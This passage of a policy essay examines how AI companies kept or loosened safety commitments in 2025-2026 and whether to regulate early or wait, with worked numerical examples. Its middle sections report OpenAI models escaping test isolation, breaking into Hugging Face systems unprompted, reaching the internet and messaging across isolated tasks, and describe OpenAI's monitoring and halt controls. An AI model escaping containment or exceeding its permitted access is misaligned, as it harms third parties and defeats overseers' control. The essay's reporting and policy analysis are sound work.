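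Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, called the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy the most significant revision yet. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, wrote that the company was "basically giving up on hard commitments" and would now rely on its own judgment of which arguments were reasonable. He still thought it better for Anthropic to retreat openly than to break the promise silently later.

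The argument about careless rivals is serious, and it would apply even to a company with no revenue. But Anthropic could have made the same argument in 2023, when it was already competing with OpenAI and Google. Since then, the competition had grown stronger and Anthropic had more to lose by falling behind. Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which it would stop while others went on, had not yet arisen. It therefore withdrew the promise before the promise had required it to stop, and nobody will find out whether it would have done so.

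OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it revised its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, when the companies were earning more than ever, OpenAI paused training twice and Anthropic delayed its next model. This suggests that growing revenue did not simply make them less willing to keep their safety promises.

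Two events led to OpenAI's first pause. During an internal test of hacking ability, with some safeguards turned down, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in an unreleased model called Astra. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development for any model at the critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it.

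OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run stayed on hold for longer. The company also separated risky work from the internet and extended its monitoring. Detectors now inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated investigators. If these find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to stop the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

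According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety. A few days earlier, Anthropic had said that its most capable models needed no pause as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

The second pause, from September 20 to October 1, covered training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. A research model had gained limited access to the internet, even after the August improvements. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI wrote during the pause, says developers should have to document the safety of every frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

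OpenAI then moved frontier training offline and used its strongest models to attack the new barriers. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that these models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet by new routes and pass messages between tasks meant to be isolated. By November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It had also begun to require reviews before a model moved from research to use by staff and again before release.

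### What the pauses cost

OpenAI wrote of "great cost" and delays but did not give a total. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quoted outside estimates that OpenAI spent $4 million to $15 million on computing just to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. The company was making $15 million in sales every three hours or so that summer. Monitoring is a larger and permanent expense, adding roughly 20% to the cost of running the monitored models.

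The lost time probably mattered more. The two pauses lasted about 25 days in total. If OpenAI had a three-month lead over a rival, they would use up more than a quarter of it. Smaller experiments continued in August, however, and some delays outlasted the pauses.

OpenAI kept selling its existing models throughout, whereas a nuclear plant owner who shuts a reactor to rebuild it has no electricity to sell. An AI company that stops training risks its future products but keeps its current income, so high revenue may make a short pause easier to afford. Its computing commitments would make a long pause much harder.

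The pauses also fit the explanation that accidents, rather than money, lead companies to heed warnings. Researchers had warned for years that capable models might escape their test environments. OpenAI paused after one of its models broke into another company's systems. The break-in exposed OpenAI to lawsuits, regulators and embarrassment, as well as to the danger itself.

### Anthropic's delay

On November 30, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the aim was to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks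 "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Anthropic was moving more than 100 technical employees from building models to safety and security. But it continued smaller research projects, which Amodei expected to recover some of the lost time, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026).

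Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. One morning's price can move for many reasons, but the rise is some evidence against the assumption that shareholders will always object to restraint. A breach or a theft could cost them far more than a six-week pause. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) describes how investors were divided before the share sale, when some wanted Amodei to talk less about catastrophe and another told Axios that the warnings were credible.

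Critics in the AI safety community were less impressed. On the day of Anthropic's market debut, more than 100 people had protested outside its headquarters, calling for a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors. Amodei proposed a law requiring developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more powerful model to improve the next one. For now, Anthropic will wait 14 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission, but that stopping AI development would be "infeasible and undesirable".

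Anthropic presented the delay as voluntary. In February it had weakened its duty to pause, and in April it had clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. The company that had made the best-known promise to stop therefore held back only after loosening that promise, which suggests that written promises are a poor guide to whether a company will hold back or go ahead. But a company can end a voluntary delay whenever it likes, and outsiders have no grounds to complain.

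### Which promises lasted

OpenAI's promise of nonprofit control survived strong commercial pressure better than any other promise, and it was the one that public officials could enforce, because two attorneys general could have gone to court over it. Their power had limits, since they accepted the end of the profit cap in the same settlement.

A clear trigger also seems to have helped companies keep their promises, especially when it put the burden of proof on them. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in 2025, and OpenAI restricted work on Astra in 2026, because neither could rule out a dangerous capability. OpenAI's Charter, by contrast, does not require OpenAI to act until it concludes that a rival is both close to success and worthy of help.

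The promises that lasted were also mostly cheap to keep. Staged release suited a company that wanted to sell access, and Anthropic could add classifiers without taking its models off the market. The profit cap would have cost more as OpenAI's value rose, and Anthropic might have lost its business if it had stopped alone while rivals continued. Six promises, mainly from two companies, are too few to show how much each feature contributed. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards, for instance, had both a usable trigger and a tolerable cost.

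California can now enforce some of these promises under SB 53, but companies choose which ones to include in the safety plans they publish. Anthropic meets its legal duties through a Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its scaling policy, and the scaling policy remains voluntary. OpenAI (2026) likewise published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet California and European law. It left practices that go beyond the legal requirements in its Preparedness Framework, which it has been rewriting since August.

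## Whether to set safety rules early or wait

AI companies made their first safety promises when they had little to lose by making them, and loosened some when they might have lost a great deal by keeping them. A legislature that acts early also has little to lose, but it has to write rules for a technology that hardly anyone understands yet.

### Collingridge's dilemma and his remedy

David Collingridge, who studied technology policy at Aston University in England, set out the dilemma that bears his name in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). By the time a technology's harms are apparent, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow". In his example, engineers could easily have changed the car's design in 1908, but nobody could foresee smog or the effects of lead in petrol. Today the harms are well known, but whole cities depend on the car.

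Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, find that later writers often cite the dilemma but give much less attention to Collingridge's proposals for dealing with it. He thought attempts to predict a new technology's effects were bound to fail, so he looked for ways to make late changes easier. He advised preferring decisions that people can correct. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, quotes his definition of such a decision as one where people can discover a mistake "quickly and cheaply" and correct it at little expense before it does much damage.

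Collingridge listed features that make a technology hard to correct: large units, long construction times, high capital costs and dependence on special infrastructure. He found them in nuclear power, high-rise housing, big irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle. A system of many small units is easier to change but loses economies of scale.

Suppose a country can build one large power station for $1 billion or twenty small ones for $60 million each, two at a time. The small ones cost $200 million more in total. If the design has a fatal flaw that shows only in operation, the country loses $1 billion on the large station but only $120 million on the first two small ones, a saving of $880 million. If *f* is the probability of such a flaw, the small stations are the better choice when

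880*f* > 200(1 − *f*), or *f* > 0.185

Croy's main objection is that nobody can do this calculation early on. In 1908 nobody could have estimated what it would cost to monitor air pollution from cars, let alone what the pollution itself would cost. If prediction is as hopeless as Collingridge believed, a planner doesn't know *f* and so can't tell how much flexibility is worth buying. Croy concludes that some useful prediction is usually possible, and that developers should pursue some correctable designs without requiring every design to be correctable.

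He seems right about the price, but the features on Collingridge's list are visible from the start. An American utility that ordered a reactor in 1966 could not know what would go wrong with it, but it did know that the plant would take years to build and be very hard to alter afterwards.

### The case for early rules

A rule is easier to agree on while only a few people are developing the technology. The biologists who set terms for recombinant DNA work in 1975 could all meet in one conference centre. But an early agreement may not bind people who enter the field later, and the DNA guidelines never became compulsory for companies.

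Early developers have also invested little in plants and products, so they lose little if a rule makes them change course. Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, describes how products later gather "economic and political interests committed to their continued use and expansion", which leaves regulators trying to catch up. But people also defend profits they only hope for. The nanotechnology industry had few sales to protect when its trade association lobbied against a study of molecular manufacturing. Regulators who act before there is revenue can therefore still face opposition.

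A design is also inexpensive to change while it exists only on paper. In the early 1960s, manufacturers could have dropped small reactor containments for the cost of some new drawings, but by 1972 a regulator feared that rejecting them could end the industry. Acting early helps only if somebody knows which change to make, though, and an early rule can commit a whole industry to one design. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, notes that military needs shaped the early choice of nuclear reactors more than safety or efficiency did, and that later developers were stuck with the result. He suggests that governments pay for research on several designs at once, so that regulators have an alternative to steer companies towards if the leading design proves dangerous.

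### The case for waiting

Parson thinks the record of the past forty years weakens the usual argument for waiting, which is that nobody can regulate a hazard they have not identified. This has been less of an obstacle than Collingridge feared, he argues, because a new technology often does harm through familiar means, such as smoke or toxic waste, and "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table". Most of the successes he describes involve familiar harms like these. Regulators have also done well with systems that have precautions built into their equipment and routines, such as civil aviation, and with risks that come from research instead of products already in use.

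Parson finds that they have done worse when the mechanism of harm was new, when the harm depended on how people responded to the technology, or when the technology was a broad, loosely defined capability. General AI fits the last two descriptions well and perhaps all three, so his optimism only partly applies to it.

Regulators may also aim at the wrong danger. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser recall in *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) that when steam trains were new, the authorities worried that passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour, and neglected exploding boilers. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance by Winter and Bullock (2026), gives two newer examples. One is a law on home taping that Congress passed in 1992 and that personal computers soon made mostly irrelevant. The other is the $100 million training-cost threshold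 in California's SB 1047. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model after apparently spending less than $6 million on the final training run of its base version. That figure leaves out earlier experiments and later training, so the model's full cost was closer to the threshold than it suggests, but a cost threshold in a statute would still have become outdated quickly.

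Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser answer that legislators can amend a bad rule, and that doing nothing is also a decision, because the technology keeps changing society. They concede that governments find revision hard, because rules are difficult to agree on in the first place and institutions tend to prefer stability.

Another reason to wait is that warnings about an untried technology convince fewer people, so any rule that legislators pass early may be too weak to matter. But people need less convincing to support a rule that costs little, and specialists can believe a warning before the technology is on sale, as the biologists did in 1975.

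Young companies also have little money for safety. Before it had customers, OpenAI would have found the monitoring it added in 2026 much harder to afford. Winter and Bullock add that a richer society may be more willing to invest in averting catastrophes. But companies with money don't always spend it on safety. After Three Mile Island, American reactor owners did not pay for research on better containments. And governments can fund safety research before an industry has revenue, as the NIH did when it tested whether bacteria carrying virus DNA could infect mice.

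### Does speculation waste attention?

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher at Darmstadt in Germany, gave a different reason not to deal with distant dangers early, which is that it uses up attention. In *If and Then* (2007), he criticised writers on nanotechnology who began with a remote possibility and ended by treating it as a fact. One such argument was that if molecular manufacturing were to arrive within 20 to 50 years, then society must prepare now for an age of abundance. The "if" is doubtful, but the reader ends up worrying about the "then". In his most striking example, people who hoped to abolish ageing suggested that anyone who objected to their research was complicit in murder, although nobody knew whether the research could succeed.

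Nordmann called ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people must not squander on "incredible futures", especially when present developments need it. He accepted some conditional forecasts. When people hear that the Netherlands will be under water if warming continues, they usually ask whether it will continue and how to stop it. He wanted the writers on nanotechnology to examine the "if" in the same way. He contrasted those writers with people who waited for a real problem to appear, as the toxicity of nanoparticles eventually did.

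The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that banning speculation would leave scientific progress without ethical guidance and rule out some of the most important work in ethics. She called speculation a red herring. In her view, an issue that may never arise can still deserve attention, so whether an issue is speculative does not determine how much attention it should get.

Nordmann's complaint fits the history of nanotechnology quite well, since grey goo drew a lot of attention but the hazard regulators could act on turned out to be nanoparticles. It fits the warning about mirror bacteria badly. That warning has the same "if and then" form, but the scientists who gave it examined the "if" in detail before they asked for restraint, and researchers give up almost nothing by holding back. Roache seems to have the stronger general argument, though Nordmann's demand that people check the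 "if" is sensible.

Attention is also less fixed than Nordmann implied. A committee that spends a day on replicators can't spend that day on nanoparticles, but public interest in replicators may have helped fund the committee. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

### A worked choice

The arguments for acting early and for waiting pull against each other, and an invented example shows what the choice depends on. Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a new technology has a hazard that would do 100 units of harm. A government can pass an early rule that costs 4 whether or not the hazard exists. Because nobody knows much yet, the rule has only a 0.5 chance of fitting the hazard, in which case it prevents all the harm:

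value of the early rule = 0.2 × 0.5 × 100 − 4 = 6

The government can also wait until the hazard, if there is one, reveals itself. A late rule then passes with probability *p*. It prevents 80 units of harm, because some has already happened, and costs 10, because companies have to change existing products:

value of waiting = 0.2 × *p* × (80 − 10) = 14*p*

Waiting is better only if 14*p* is more than 6, that is, if *p* is more than about 0.43. A government that could be sure of passing the late rule should therefore wait. The late rule costs more and prevents less, but by waiting the government avoids paying for a rule it doesn't need.

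As the industry grows, *p* is likely to fall. If a unit is $1 billion and there are five companies, the late rule costs each of them $2 billion. The $80 billion of harm it prevents, spread over 100 million people, comes to $800 each. Every company therefore has a strong reason to hire lobbyists and hardly any of the people do, even though the rule is worth eight times what it costs. Some scientists are also an obstacle, according to the European Environment Agency, because they want very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm.

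The government could also pass the early rule and still try to pass the late one if the early rule misses. This adds 0.2 × 0.5 × *p* × 70, or 7*p*, to the value of the early rule. The values of *p* in the table are guesses, chosen to show the effect of growing resistance.

| The industry when the hazard appears | *p* | Wait | Early rule only | Early rule, then a late one if needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
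| Nothing on sale | 0.9 | 12.6 | 6 | 12.3 |
| A few small companies | 0.6 | 8.4 | 6 | 10.2 |
| Large companies with expensive plants | 0.3 | 4.2 | 6 | 8.1 |
| A major employer and political donor | 0.1 | 1.4 | 6 | 6.7 |

Acting early and correcting the mistake later beats waiting unless *p* is above about 0.86. But this assumes that a badly aimed early rule does no damage beyond its cost of 4. Such a rule might make the late rule harder to pass, because companies can say the government already regulates them or because regulators have lost credibility. If *p* would have been 0.6 and a mistaken early rule halves it, acting early and correcting later is worth 8.1, slightly less than waiting.

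The example also assumes that the early rule is certain to pass, which makes it look better than it may be. If the rule has only a 50% chance of passing, because few legislators believe the warning, its value drops to 3 and waiting is better whenever *p* is above 0.21. But legislators don't need to think the hazard is likely to favour the early rule. At a cost of 4 and a 0.5 chance of fitting, the rule breaks even if the hazard's probability is 8%.

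Parson writes that advocates of control often lose the first round or two to resistance, but their chances improve over time, because the harm becomes more obvious as the industry grows and engineers show that controls are affordable. Countries put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. If a late rule has a 0.3 chance of passing each time legislators vote on it, and the votes are independent, it has a 0.66 chance of passing within three votes. The harm continues between votes, however, so the rule prevents less than 80 by the time it passes. Parson accepts that this pattern counts as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime.

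### What economists say about waiting

In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained why the risk of irreversible damage matters in decisions such as whether to develop a wild area. A government that leaves the area alone can still develop it next year, but it can't bring the wilderness back after developing it. Delaying development therefore has an extra value, now usually called option value, if better information is coming. This is true even if the government cares only about the average outcome and not about risk.

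The same reasoning applies to adopting a technology. Suppose a technology is worth 10 a year if it is safe and does a net harm of 35 a year if it is not, and the chance that it is harmful is 0.2. A year of use has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 35 = 1, so irreversibly adopting it for two years has an expected value of 2. If a country will learn by the end of the first year whether the technology is safe, even without adopting it, the country can wait and use it in the second year only if it is safe. Waiting then has an expected value of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

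Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, built this logic into a model of a whole economy. Each sector uses either an old technology or a new one that improves faster. There is some probability, μ, that the new one will cause a disaster, and after a disaster some sectors cannot switch back. People learn by watching the clock. Every year without a disaster makes one less likely, and μ falls at the rate

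dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive if one were coming. In their numerical example μ starts at 20%, and a disaster that was coming would take 20 years on average. After 20 quiet years μ would be down to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

They found that a planner should introduce the new technology gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. In their example, which assumes that half the sectors could never switch back, full adoption takes about 40 years, or almost 60 if the technology improves faster. Faster improvement slows adoption because, in the model, a more capable technology does more harm when it goes wrong, and faster growth makes a short delay matter less to the long-run total. This holds only when the possible damage is larger than what the technology produces. When the damage is small, faster improvement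 is a reason to adopt sooner.

Companies in the model adopt too quickly because they bear only part of the harm. They may also adopt in the wrong order, since a use that does great damage to society can be quite safe for the company. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore suggest taxing the use of the technology sector by sector or, if that is too complicated, temporarily barring it from the sectors where it could do the most harm. They warn that their conclusions depend on their assumptions. The 40 and 60 years are not a timetable, since they come from guesses about growth and disaster that could easily be wrong.

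Gans disputes the assumption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model that people learn about harm at the same rate however little they use the technology. Gans instead assumes that harms show up only in use, so nobody learns anything by waiting. The table shows how much this matters for the technology worth 10 or −35 a year. Each cell gives the expected value over two years.

| | Evidence arrives with time | Evidence comes only from use |
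|---|---|---|
| Adoption can be reversed | Adopt now: 9; wait: 8 | Adopt now: 9; wait: 1 |
| Adoption cannot be reversed | Adopt now: 2; wait: 8 | Adopt now: 2; wait: 1 |

Waiting wins in only one cell, where the evidence comes by itself and there is no way back. Where adoption is irreversible and evidence comes from use, partial adoption is better than either extreme. In Gans's model the chance of spotting a harm equals the share *x* of possible users who have adopted the technology. With these numbers the expected value is then

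1 + 8*x* − 7*x*²

which is highest, at about 3.3, when a little over half of them adopt in the first year.

Gans says that laboratory testing works well for drugs and building materials, which behave much the same outside the laboratory. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology, as students do with AI. That makes his case for learning through use fairly strong for harms such as misinformation or poor schooling, which begin small and leave time to respond. His case is much weaker for a hazard whose first clear sign is the catastrophe. For example, nobody should release a few mirror bacteria to find out whether they spread. Gans was writing mainly about harms that begin small, and he associates catastrophic risk with a more general AI than existed at the time.

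Winter and Bullock point out that regulation tends to be harder to reverse than people expect, so a heavy rule passed in ignorance closes off options just as hasty adoption does. Option value is therefore a reason to risk whichever mistake is easier to undo, whether that means regulating or delaying.

### How often early rules are false alarms

Critics of precaution say that it would lead to many rules against harmless things. When preparing the European Environment Agency's first volume on late lessons, its editors asked industry representatives for examples but received no suitable ones. Hansen and Tickner then searched the literature and interviewed experts in universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms and accepted four of them.

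Hansen and Tickner took their definition of a false positive from an earlier article, *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). The definition requires that a regulator acted and that later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Acid rain did not meet this definition. Some critics had called it harmless, but an American government programme found that it had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests. Hansen and Tickner counted it among the real risks.

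The link between mobile phones and brain cancer was classed as unsettled because few studies had followed people for more than ten years. A review for the World Health Organization concluded in 2024 that the phones probably do not cause brain cancer. Other unsettled cases may also turn out to be harmless, so four is the minimum number of harmless cases.

The sample has other limits. Most of the 88 cases came from a handful of books and articles, so the list reflects what a few writers, several of them opponents of regulation, chose to complain about. The definition also excludes products that companies withdrew because of public fear or possible lawsuits, and official statements that fell short of a rule. Most importantly, four in 88 is the share of accusations that held up. Measuring how often early rules are mistaken would require starting from a list of early rules.

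The worked example suggests that the rate of false alarms matters less than either side assumes. Its early rule prevents harm only when the hazard exists and the rule fits, which happens one time in ten. The other nine times, the rule would look like a waste of money afterwards, yet on average the policy's benefits exceed its costs. More depends on how much damage a mistaken rule does and how easily the government can remove it. The four historical false alarms mostly wasted money, but the American swine flu campaign of 1976 also caused some deaths and diverted resources from other health risks.

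### Rules that tighten in stages

A government can apply Collingridge's advice to its own rules by starting with ones that are cheap and easy to correct, and preparing stricter ones in case it needs them. Winter and Bullock propose this for AI. They think that within ten years AI may transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, but that nobody knows how. They also think governments will need years to learn to regulate it. So they want governments to avoid heavy rules for now and spend almost without limit on preparation. They argue that this spending would be justified even if 95% of the preparations turned out to be useless.

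| Stage | What AI developers would have to do | When it would begin |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Publish safety plans, and give the government more sensitive information in confidence | Now |
| Audits | Let outsiders check whether the plans are adequate and whether the company follows them | Once reporting is working |
| If-then rules | Meet stricter requirements written in advance | When a specified trigger occurs |

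Reporting takes companies very little effort. Winter and Bullock say that a rule the Biden administration proposed would have required about five companies to each email the Commerce Department every few months. They also want protection for employees who report serious dangers even if no law has been broken, more government testing of models, and more expert staff than current rules require. They would let an agency decide which models count as the most advanced, so that definitions don't go out of date as SB 1047's would have. They admit that an agency is less directly accountable to voters than a legislature is.

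In the worked choice, these measures are meant to raise *p*. Each increase of 0.1 adds 1.4 to the value of waiting, so a reporting duty that subtracts 1 is worthwhile if it raises *p* by more than about 0.07. It plausibly could, because officials who have been reading reports for years will recognise a hazard sooner and have better evidence to show legislators.

A trigger written into law could raise *p* much further, because the rule would take effect unless the industry could assemble a majority to stop it. Without a trigger, people who want a late rule must assemble a majority against a rich industry. Companies' own if-then promises lack this protection, since a company can rewrite its policy at any time.

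Winter and Bullock consider the objection that officials given new powers will look for reasons to use them. They reply that collecting information and testing models are weak powers, and that elected politicians can supervise the agencies. Because of this risk, they leave out broader emergency powers, and cite the Department of War's dispute with Anthropic as an example of how a government might abuse them. Their reply applies less well to if-then rules, which are a stronger power than reporting.

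Winter and Bullock are less persuasive on why governments should avoid all heavier rules for now. They argue that a bad federal law would be hard to undo, noting that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. But a Congress that passes so few laws will also struggle to pass a late rule. In the worked choice, when *p* is low, it is better to act early unless the early rule would be very expensive or very unlikely to fit. Winter and Bullock think heavy rules on AI would be both, and they may be right, but that is a judgment about AI and doesn't follow from the aim of keeping options open.

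Legislators also have to choose what triggers a rule. The simplest trigger is a date, which Illinois has used for its audits. Companies then know what is coming and when, but also how long they have to get it postponed, as happened with Europe's duties on high-risk uses of AI. A trigger tied to the danger itself, such as a model that can break into well-defended computer systems, is harder to define and gives companies a reason to dispute test results. But it might be harder to postpone, because politicians would have to defend the delay just after somebody had shown that the danger was real.
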